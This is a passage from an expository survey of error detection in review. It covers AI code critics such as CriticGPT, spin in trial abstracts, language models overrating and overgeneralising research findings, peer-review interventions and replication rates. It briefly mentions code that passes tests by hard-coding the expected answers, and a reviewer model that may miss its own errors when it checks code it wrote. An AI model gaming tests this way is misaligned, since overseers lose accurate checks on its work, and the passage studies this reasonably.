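CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked to review the code, both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The experiment excluded bugs that the AI critic always caught, which should have helped the humans, but CriticGPT had been trained on bugs planted in the same way. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, judges who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor performance mainly to making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of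 particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

The model also invented more bugs than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs and raised more false alarms, much as Edmundson's developers did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques that were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs. Compared with critiques by contractors working alone, theirs were more complete but contained more invented bugs. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they probably missed most of what CriticGPT missed.

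In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without its help, second contractors marked down only 6% of flawless answers. This comparison slightly overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

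Help from an AI critic made no clear difference on hard programming-competition problems. Contractors saw two AI-written solutions, only one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running either. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and the critic also failed to spot the bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic failed because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault.

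### Reviewing AI-written code since CriticGPT

CriticGPT judged a short piece of code in isolation, but its successor at OpenAI, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), can open the rest of the project and run the code. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change within the company.

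Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some detections to get fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making when

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes half an hour and that a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to losing another half hour. If the bug would waste ten hours, the reviewer should mention it even when only 10% sure. If it would waste one hour, the reviewer should be at least 67% sure before mentioning it. A reviewer tuned for everyday programming may therefore report too few possible bugs for research in which one bug could reverse the conclusion.

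The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes that people wrote. These figures do not show how many comments were right, since an author can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. They also leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed.

A test on bugs that people had already confirmed is more informative. The reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex, and cutting its thinking time reduced its performance more on the AI-written code. The bugs in the two sets may have differed in difficulty. But the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so it plausibly missed some of the same errors in both roles. Trębacz and colleagues judge that the reviewer remains about as effective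 on AI-written code, which fits the code authors' responses better than the results of this test.

They also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. If programmers then read the code less carefully, bugs the model tends to miss are more likely to get through.

### What running the code can show

Readers can check a program by running it, which they can't do with an argument in prose. But they have to choose inputs that expose the errors and then notice that the output is wrong. In the experiment by Basili and Selby, the testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers reported 70% of those. About a fifth of all the faults were therefore visible but unreported.

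Those testers had a specification of what the program should do. Researchers usually run an analysis because nobody knows the answer yet, so a wrong but plausible number can go unnoticed. They can test the program by running it on made-up data that contain an effect of known size and checking whether it reports that size.

Tests also cover only what their author thought of. Reviewers have to read the code to find out whether a change that passes every test still deserves rejection by the project's maintainers, for example because it hard-codes the answers the tests expect.

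Basili and Selby's experiment left out errors in the specification itself. Suppose a researcher measures how often an AI model refuses dangerous requests by counting the replies that contain the word "sorry". The program may do this correctly, pass its tests and give the same total to everyone who reruns it. But it will also count as a refusal a reply in which the model says sorry for being brief and then gives the instructions. Rerunning the program also won't reveal whether the choice of requests was biased or the paper's conclusion is stronger than the results justify.

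## Whether readers and reviewers see through overstated conclusions

In an invented trial of a migraine drug with 400 patients, the researchers decided in advance that their main outcome would be the fall in headache days per month. The fall was 2.1 days with the drug and 2.0 with a placebo, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 70% of the time (p = 0.70). They then compared the treatments within twelve subgroups. Among the 60 patients over 65, the fall was 3.4 days with the drug and 1.9 with the placebo (p = 0.03, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). In the abstract, they led with the result in older patients and called the drug a promising option for migraine.

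Every number in that abstract can be right. But even if the drug does nothing, tests on twelve separate subgroups will produce at least one significant benefit about a quarter of the time. Someone who reruns the code or checks the sums will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, a reader has to find out which outcome was the main one, look up its result and compare it with the conclusion. If the abstract omits the main result, the reader also needs the full paper or the public registry where the authors recorded their plan.

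*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) defined spin in such trials as reporting that stresses a benefit although the main outcome showed no significant difference, or that distracts readers from that result. Such reporting counts as spin whatever the motive, and the trial's authors may well believe what they write.

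The migraine researchers could also have stressed a secondary outcome, such as better sleep, or called the main result encouraging. If they had compared the drug with an older one, they might have concluded that the two work equally well, although failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Chiu and colleagues (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, defined spin more broadly to include any reporting that makes results look more favourable. Their definition also applies to studies without a null result, for example when authors claim a cause that their design can't establish or extend a finding to patients they didn't study.

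### How common spin is

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues went through 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clear main outcome that was not statistically significant. Of these 72 reports, 58% had spin in the abstract's conclusions, 50% had it in the main text's conclusions, and 18% had it in the title.

Later counts of spin in trials with null results are mostly similar. Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials*, found it in 53% of 66. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) reports spin in only 35% of 71 trials, most often as optimistic language such as "trend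 toward improvement".

The definition of spin can greatly change the measured rate. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) used a list of seven items, one of which was failing to mention the treatment's side effects, so an abstract could count as spun without exaggerating anything. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that physiotherapists exaggerate more than cancer specialists. Differences in definition also make it hard to tell whether spin has become more or less common since 2006.

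Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) found spin in 84% of 128 abstracts of studies that did not assign treatments at random (*Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*). The most common form was causal language. If patients who chose a treatment did better, they may have been healthier to begin with, so the data can't support the claim that "the treatment improved survival."

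For machine-learning papers, the closest figure to a rate of overstated conclusions is the share of abstracts that claim state-of-the-art performance. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that this share often exceeds 30% at major conferences. Such a claim usually means that a system had the highest average score over a set of tests. The paper argues that authors routinely treat a marginal lead in that average as proof that their system is better in general. Some of the claims are surely justified, so the 30% figure does not measure how many papers overstate their results.

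*RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure overstatement. The method takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, retrieves the evidence for each from the rest of the paper, and scores how far the wording goes beyond that evidence. It would also catch a claim that rests on too few experiments, even if every result was positive.

### Experiments on readers

In 2014 Boutron and another group of colleagues published an experiment with 300 clinicians on whether spin changes what readers believe. The participants included people who had written trial reports or run trials, as The ASCO Post reported in *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, so they should have been hard to mislead. Each read one abstract of a cancer trial whose main outcome was not significant, either as published or rewritten without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how beneficial they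 thought the treatment would be.

The clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. They also rated the trials as less rigorous, so some of them had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but this didn't stop the group from rating the treatment higher.

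In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (2017), Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues studied 567 primary care doctors in Japan. The doctors who read an overstated conclusion rated the treatment about the same as the others did, and rated the conclusion almost a full point less valid. More than 60% said they had relied mainly on the results section.

Shinohara and colleagues changed only the conclusion, and they added the main result to any abstract that lacked it, so the doctors could always check the conclusion against that result. Some of the conclusions were barely overstated. One began with strong evidence that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes and then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep and mood. Only 11% of the invited doctors opened the study's website, and they may have been unusually keen readers of research.

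The two experiments may not conflict, since a rise of about 0.2 points would fit within both confidence intervals. Spin probably has a small effect on trained readers when the main result is easy to see, and a larger one when that result is hard to find or left out.

Spin sways patients more easily. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, gave each of 900 members of an online community for patients and carers a news story about a drug, either with spin or rewritten without it.

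| Readers | Text | Change in rated benefit with spin (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | +0.71 |
| 567 primary care doctors | Abstracts of psychiatric trials, with the main result always included | −0.07 |
| 300 patients and carers | News about animal or laboratory studies | +1.7 |
| 300 patients and carers | News about early trials without randomisation | +1.8 |
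| 300 patients and carers | News about later randomised trials | +2.3 |

The effects in the news experiments are partly due to how the researchers made the plain versions. Besides deleting spin, they added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for use in patients. When a study had several spun news stories, the researchers picked the one with the most spin, so typical stories probably mislead people less.

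Spin in news coverage of trials often originates in the scientists' own abstracts. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz et al., 2012) compared the abstracts of 41 trials with their press releases and news coverage. When the abstract contained spin, the same spin appeared in the press release and the news in 16 of 17 cases. When the abstract contained none, press officers added spin in only three of 24 cases.

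In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) invented a trial of two drugs for back pain. They asked 297 people, mostly students in health subjects, to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the first drug was better. The median answer was 1 for a plain abstract with a non-significant result, and 6 when the abstract instead stressed favourable subgroups and used phrases such as "much better".

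Part of that jump occurred because readers of the plain abstract disagreed too strongly. The first drug did do slightly better in the trial, with p = 0.06. When Jankowski and colleagues kept the same average difference but changed p to 0.04, the median rose from 1 to 7 without any spin. Adding spin to the significant result made no further difference, perhaps because the answers were already at the top of the scale.

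These averages don't show how many readers detected the spin. A rise of 0.71 points could mean that spin influenced every clinician slightly or that it completely misled a few. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) does report that most physiotherapists who read a spun abstract failed to spot the spin, though their confidence in the treatment was only moderately higher than that of colleagues who read a version without spin.

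### What referees do about it

In the emergency medicine experiment with the invented migraine trial, only a third of the referees pointed out that the results did not support the conclusions. Yet referees are better placed than most readers to notice spin, because they have the full paper and a duty to criticise it.

Lazarus and colleagues also examined the referees' reports on the 128 non-randomised studies. Referees identified at least one example of spin in 55% of the manuscripts. They listed 123 examples, and the authors completely removed two thirds of them. But the referees missed spin in the abstract conclusions of 97 papers. Even if the other 31 papers all had spin there and the referees caught it every time, they would have caught it in only 24% of the papers that had it.

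Perhaps referees concentrate on the methods and results and treat the abstract as a summary that needs no separate check. In 15% of the papers, referees even asked for more spin, and in 11 of those 19 papers the authors added it. Referees who ask authors to bring out the importance of their findings may not realise that they are in effect asking for exaggeration.

Referees seem to find more spin when looking for it is part of the job. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, has its reviewers and editors check that final reports interpret results appropriately. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* found that they identified spin in 55 of 64 reports (86%), and that the authors addressed the comments in 47 of those 55. This resembles the experiments in which programmers found more security flaws when asked to look for them. But the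 Lazarus study covered different reports, and without a separate count of the spin in the PCORI reports, we can't tell what share of it the reviewers and editors caught.

Asking authors to remove spin may not be enough. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* summarises a randomised trial by Ghannad and colleagues, in which an editorial request to remove spin from the abstract's conclusion had no significant effect.

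More intensive editing may help. HealthDay reported on a comparison of trial abstracts as submitted and as published. At five leading general medical journals, 72% of the abstracts improved in at least one respect, compared with 48% at other journals. Among individual aspects, the gap was widest for conclusions, which changed in 48% of abstracts at the leading journals and 27% at the others. Leading journals have more professional editors as well as sought-after referees, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

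### Language models as readers

People increasingly read research through summaries by language models, so it matters whether the models discount spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the cancer abstracts from the 2014 experiment. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the difference among clinicians.

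Even the models that were good at recognising spin rated treatments much higher when the abstracts contained it. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time. These models could identify spin when asked but did not apply that ability unprompted, much like the programmers who overlooked a familiar security flaw until someone warned them.

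When Yun and colleagues prompted the models to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell to 1.14 points. Telling the models whether the abstract contained spin reduced the difference less, to 1.94 points. Asking them to look for spin first also helped on a second set of 150 abstracts from other branches of medicine, but by less.

The models also passed spin on when Yun and colleagues had them rewrite the abstracts in plain language. Three models then rated the treatments from the rewritten versions, and treatments from spun abstracts still scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than those from unspun ones, depending on the rater. These models are now old, and the raters were models rather than patients.

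Models can also add exaggeration when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical mistake is to drop a detail that limits the finding, so that "the drug helped patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

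A model that can open only the abstract is at a further disadvantage, because authors usually put their doubts in the discussion. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model grade how strongly papers stated their main claim in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion.

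Language models from late 2026 still overstate. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how well three of them, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, judged how far existing papers already answered a research question. Each question was based on a published paper, but parts of it were changed. When two core parts were changed or the question was moved to a distant field, most of the models' claims that a paper came close to answering it were wrong.

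When the models then checked each paper separately, with the full text if available, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (87%) and 15 of 245 correct claims about questions with only one changed part (6%). These rates are far better than any that referees have achieved with spin, but comparing one claim with one paper is a much narrower task than reviewing a manuscript.

Software can also look for outcome switching, a kind of spin in which researchers register one main outcome before a trial and then report a different one as the main outcome. Readers may be unable to detect this from the paper alone. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) used open-source models to compare registered outcomes with reported ones. Their system classified 90% of 2,496 test cases correctly, though smaller models trained specifically for the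 task did better. The method requires a public record of what the researchers planned, which is routine for clinical trials but uncommon in most other research.

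## Trials of checklists, statistical referees and structured review

Journals have mostly tested aids that help reviewers notice gaps in a report. If a trial report doesn't explain how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, a checklist can remind the reviewer to ask. But if the report says that doctors alternated between two treatments as patients arrived, no item on the checklist is missing. The reviewer has to know that alternation is a poor method because a doctor who knows which treatment comes next can choose whom to enrol. An aid that helps reviewers notice gaps may not help them notice unsound methods, and most of the trials measured only how well authors reported their work.

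### Adding a statistical referee

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a trial at Medicina Clínica, a weekly Spanish medical journal. The editors chose two clinical reviewers for each manuscript, as usual. A computer program then assigned the manuscript to one of four groups. The first group had only the clinical reviewers, and the second also had a statistical referee. In the third, the clinical reviewers received a letter suggesting that they use a reporting checklist. The fourth had both the referee and the letter.

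Two raters scored each manuscript before and after review without knowing which group it was in. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of 36 items, for a total of 36 to 180. The 115 manuscripts in the main analysis started at an average of 84.5. Those with a statistical referee gained about 10 points and the others fewer than 5, a difference of 5.5. Suggesting a checklist added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

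The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 6.7 for the effect of the referee, but this looks too narrow. The gains had a standard deviation of 6.4, which for 115 manuscripts implies an interval of roughly 3 to 8, and a secondary analysis in the same paper gives 3.4 to 8.5. The referees still clearly helped, but the wider interval for the checklist would run from about −1.5 to 3.3, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from it.

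A gain of 5.5 points amounts to one extra point on five or six of the 36 items. The largest gains, of 0.4 to 0.5 points each, were for quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design. Referees can't change the design of a finished study, so the higher design scores probably reflect clearer descriptions. The manuscripts' authors may have corrected their statistics or only explained them better, and Cobo and colleagues did not record what the referees asked for. These manuscripts also had three reviewers instead of two, and a third clinical reviewer might have helped too.

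The same journal later tried a more thorough use of checklists. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial in which a senior statistician checked 92 manuscripts against the relevant reporting guidelines, spending about 70 minutes on each and making 13 or 14 suggestions. Authors received this extra review for 51 manuscripts, chosen at random. Of these, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the rest. But the average benefit was only 0.25 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54, and the team concluded that it had not definitively shown an improvement.

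Most of the statistician's suggestions followed the guideline closely, such as a request to describe the patients at the start of the study. Others went beyond it and tested the method. For example, the statistician drew on their own knowledge to ask whether the results changed if the authors divided a numerical variable into categories at a different point.

Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less fully than those of the ordinary reviewers. Some suggestions may have come too late to follow. For example, an author who never worked out how many patients the study needed can't supply the reasoning afterwards.

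*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled the randomised trials available by mid-2015. Adding a statistical referee raised the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average manuscript with a statistical referee would score higher than about 72% of those without one. The estimate comes from only 105 manuscripts in two trials, both run by the same team at Medicina Clínica.

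The pooled effect of checklists was 0.19 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.61). This average combines the 2007 letter, which reviewers were free to ignore, with the statistician's item-by-item review in the later trial, so it is a poor guide to the effect of either. Raters in all these trials scored whole manuscripts rather than counting errors, so the trials did not measure what share of errors statistical referees catch.

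### How often journals use statistical referees

Even leading journals often don't use a statistical referee. *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (Hardwicke and Goodman, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 364 biomedical journals, 107 of which gave usable answers. Of these, 23% sent every research article to a statistical referee, while 34% sent 10% or fewer. In a similar survey in 1998, 33% sent every article. Actual use is probably lower, since editors who use statistical referees may be more likely to answer a survey about them.

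Editors who used statistical referees thought highly of them. Among the 71 journals that sent more than a tenth of their articles for statistical review, 73% reported that it led to an important change at least half the time. Few editors worried much about the cost or about finding suitable referees. *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* describes a shortage of statistical referees, but prestigious journals can more easily pay for those available.

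A referee's comment improves a paper only if it leads to a correction. Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study by Schriger and colleagues at an emergency medicine journal, where many errors that statistical referees had flagged still appeared in print. Some comments never reached the authors. Some authors ignored or disputed comments, others said they had fixed problems when they hadn't, and no editor followed up.

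### A checklist for novices

In the Spanish trial of 2007, nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used the checklist. A tool called COBPeer makes the reviewer go through every item. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues gave it to 119 people, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial (*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 2019). After online training, each used the tool on one manuscript, with a suggested limit of 30 minutes.

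The tool has nine items. Eight concern whether the report is complete, for example whether it explains how patients were randomised and describes the treatment's harms. For the ninth, the reviewer compares the manuscript with the trial's public registration to check for outcome switching. The correct answers came from pairs of experienced researchers who judged the same manuscripts.

The novices classified an average of 6.39 of the nine items correctly. Chauvin and colleagues then checked the journals' original reviews of the same manuscripts, about 2.5 per manuscript, and counted an item as flagged if any reviewer had raised it. By that measure, the ordinary reviewers classified an average of 5.03 items correctly.

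The two groups differed more than these averages suggest, and the detection and false alarm rates are more informative. A reviewer who flagged nothing would have scored 5.46, more than the ordinary reviewers did, because most items were adequate.

| Item | Novices: detected | Novices: false alarms | Usual review: detected | Usual review: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
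| Method of randomisation | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| Number of patients at each stage | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
| All nine items | 84% | 37% | 19% | 20% |

Across all nine items, the ordinary reviewers flagged adequate reporting about as often as inadequate reporting, so their comments gave an editor almost no information about which items had problems. The novices did much better, but on a typical manuscript they wrongly flagged two items while correctly flagging three. They flagged the reporting of harms in almost every manuscript, which made those flags nearly useless.

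Many of the false alarms were probably real but unimportant gaps. The tool marks an item as inadequate if any of several details is missing, but the experienced researchers counted a gap only if it would make the trial harder to combine with others in a systematic review. When they rechecked all 372 false alarms from both groups, they changed their minds about only eight. An author can fix a trivial gap quickly, but an editor who sees many such flags may stop taking them seriously.

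The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool. The novices had training, knew they were in a study and had nothing else to do, while the ordinary reviewers had a whole paper to judge and no instructions to check these nine items. Even so, one novice with a narrow task caught 22 of the 36 switched outcomes, while teams of ordinary reviewers caught four. Switched outcomes matter because they can make a failed trial look successful. The novices could find them without much expertise because the tool specified which two documents to compare.

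### Reminders and requests

Reminding ordinary reviewers what to check would be cheaper than recruiting extra people. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. One covered reports of trial results at seven journals, and the other covered trial protocols (detailed plans for trials) at BMJ Open. For half of the manuscripts, reviewers also got an email listing ten important items that authors often report badly.

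The reminder email made no clear difference to the 421 published manuscripts. Reports of results adequately covered 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. For protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

Reviewers had nevertheless acted on the emailed reminder. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviews of 533 of the manuscripts. Reviewers who got the reminder asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, and the others on 13.1%. However, authors adequately reported only about 55% of the items reviewers raised.

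Ramirez and colleagues also blame the high rejection rate, because the gap of 8.0 percentage points fell to 4.2 when they counted only requests about published manuscripts. But they divided those requests by the number of items in all the manuscripts, including rejected ones. Among published manuscripts, reviewers queried 20.5% of items with the reminder and 13.0% without it, so the gap was still 7.5 points. With the reminder, 11.5% of items were both queried by reviewers and adequately reported in the published article, compared with 6.9% without it.

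That suggests a gain of up to four or five percentage points, which is within the confidence intervals of both original trials. The reminder may therefore have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely. Even with the reminder, the published protocols fell short on more than half of the ten items.

Giving reviewers the information they need does not seem to be enough either. Speich and colleagues cite a trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers received the registered main outcome of the study they were reviewing, but the published papers were no more likely to match the registration. The COBPeer novices had to compare the paper with the registration and record an answer, which may be why they caught so many switched outcomes.

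Asking authors to check their own manuscripts has also had little effect. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE. For half of them, the journal asked authors to fill in a checklist giving the page where they had dealt with each item. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

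No accepted manuscript in either group met every requirement, though this was a very demanding standard. Reporting clearly improved on only one of the checklist's 38 parts, which covered how the animals were kept. The share of manuscripts with adequate details on this rose from 52% to 74%. Reporting of randomisation and blinding, which matters more for judging whether the results are reliable, did not clearly improve.

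A strict editorial check may work better. Hair and colleagues mention that after ten Nature journals made authors complete a different checklist when revising their papers, reporting in those journals improved relative to comparable journals. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had an expert in the reporting guideline for randomised trials evaluate manuscripts at BMJ Open. Speich and colleagues say this trial and the 2011 Spanish one showed a strong improvement. That overstates the Spanish result, and the BMJ Open trial included only 24 manuscripts. Still, the idea that someone has to insist on the changes fits the other evidence.

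### Errors in complete reports

Some of these studies of reporting contain errors that a reporting checklist would not catch. The abstract by Hair and colleagues gives the number of accepted manuscripts as 762, but the two groups it lists, of 340 and 332, add up to 672. The abstract by Ramirez and colleagues gives an average of 13.1% with the other group's confidence interval, 18.6% to 23.6%. A table in the same paper has the correct interval, 11.3% to 14.9%.

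Both abstracts contain the information a guideline would require, so a reviewer who checked only that the group sizes and confidence intervals were there would have passed them. A reader can find the first error with simple arithmetic and the second by noticing that an average lies outside its own confidence interval. The apparent mistake in the Spanish trial of 2007 is harder to find, because the reader has to recalculate the interval from a standard deviation given elsewhere in the paper.

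### Reviewing the plan before the results

Reviewers of a finished study often find problems that the authors can no longer fix. In a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they have any results. Reviewers criticise the plan and the researchers revise it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Once the study is finished, reviewers check whether the researchers did so, labelled any extra analyses as unplanned, and drew conclusions that the results support.

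Held, Steigmiller and colleagues (2020) published a plan of this kind in *Is reporting quality in medical publications associated with biostatisticians as co-authors?*, proposing to compare medical papers that statisticians from their centre had co-written with papers that had no such co-author. A reviewer could object that researchers who seek out a statistician may be more careful in other ways too. The team can still choose a better comparison group if the objection comes at the planning stage, but after the study they might only be able to mention the problem as a limitation.

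Unlike a reporting checklist, this format has reviewers judge whether a method is sound while there is still time to change it. A positive result can't make reviewers less critical, as it did with the invented antibiotics trial, because there is no result yet. The agreed plan also makes it harder to hide a disappointing main result behind a favourable subgroup.

Registered reports contain many more negative results than ordinary papers. In a 2021 comparison of psychology papers, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports. The format may not account for the whole difference, because many of the registered reports were replications and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. The comparison also covers only published results, so it doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers catch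 in a study plan.

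## Replication projects as a measure of what review let through

Researchers can study what reviewers let through in ordinary papers, rather than in papers with planted errors, by repeating published studies with new data and counting how many results replicate.

Replication projects can't measure what share of unsound papers reviewers catch, because they leave out the papers that reviewers rejected. Suppose one journal receives 100 sound manuscripts and 900 unsound ones, and publishes all the sound ones and 100 of the unsound. Its reviewers have caught 89% of the unsound papers. Another journal receives 100 of each and publishes them all, so its reviewers have caught none. If sound results always replicate and unsound ones never do, both journals have a replication rate of 50%. The rate is still useful for judging how far to trust a published paper.

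### The large replications

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Volunteer teams picked from articles published in 2008, starting with the first 20 in each journal, and normally repeated the article's last experiment. They used the original materials when they could get them and asked the original authors to comment on their plans.

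Other teams tried to limit their own choice of which studies to replicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, included all 18 papers published in two leading journals over four years that reported laboratory experiments comparing separate groups of people. A later project included every eligible social science experiment published in Nature or Science between 2010 and 2015 (Center for Open Science, *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?*, 2018). Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, started from 53 high-impact cancer papers.

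Two large replication projects published results in 2026. SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, drew papers at random from well-known journals in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which published its results in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), chose experiments by method rather than by fame or topic. It searched Brazilian papers for three common techniques: a test on cultured cells, a measure of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. It then assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which did not know the original result.

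A result counts as replicated in the table if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The last column gives the share of results expected to replicate if every original effect were real and as large as reported.

| Project | Source of the papers | Positive results retested | Replicated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | Three journals, 2008 | 97 | 36% | 92% |
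| Experimental economics (2016) | Two journals, 2011–2014 | 18 | 61% | 92% |
| Nature and Science (2018) | Social science experiments, 2010–2015 | 21 | 62% | Close to 100% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | High-impact papers, 2010–2012 | 97, from at most 23 papers | 43% | 87% |
| SCORE (2026) | 54 journals, 2009–2018 | 274, from 164 papers | 49% of papers | About 93% |
| Brazilian biomedicine (2026) | Papers using three methods, 1998–2017 | 45 | 20% | At least 80% for 35 of the 45 |

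(The figure of 93% is the average of SCORE's published figures for replications with new and with existing data. The one for Nature and Science follows from the design, since those replications were large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects half the reported size.)

The table is a poor guide to which fields are more reliable. The 61% replication rate for economics comes from only 18 studies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 83%. In SCORE, which covered economics more broadly, 42.5% of 24 economics papers replicated, compared with 49% of 58 psychology papers. Tyner and colleagues found no clear difference between disciplines.

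Replicators also can't repeat everything they choose. The cancer team planned 193 experiments and completed 50, partly because papers did not describe their methods fully and authors did not share data or materials. Reviewers had passed those papers too, but the 43% figure leaves many of them out. SCORE's teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Nobody knows whether studies that are cheap and quick to repeat are more or less reliable than the rest.

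The replication rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the SCORE results and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined effect was significant, which counts the original study as evidence for itself. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that a real but exaggerated effect can easily fail.

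### Why fewer results replicated than expected

The expected rates in the table are averages of statistical power, the chance that a study will get a significant result if the effect has a given size. In the psychology project the average power was 92%, so about 89 of the 97 positive results should have replicated, but only 35 did.

The simplest explanation is that many of the original effects did not exist. If a share *t* of the effects are real and exactly as large as reported, and the rest are zero, the expected replication rate is

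*t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.025,

where 0.025 is the chance that a nonexistent effect produces a significant result in the right direction. For psychology this gives *t* = 38%, and for SCORE 52%.

But real effects can be smaller than reported, which makes them harder to detect in a replication. A replication with 92% power for the reported effect has only about 39% power if the true effect is half as large. So if all the psychology effects had been real but half the reported size, about 38 of the 97 would have replicated, close to the 35 that did. The average effect in the replications was in fact half the original average. We therefore can't tell from the 36% figure alone whether most findings in the literature are false or all are true but exaggerated.

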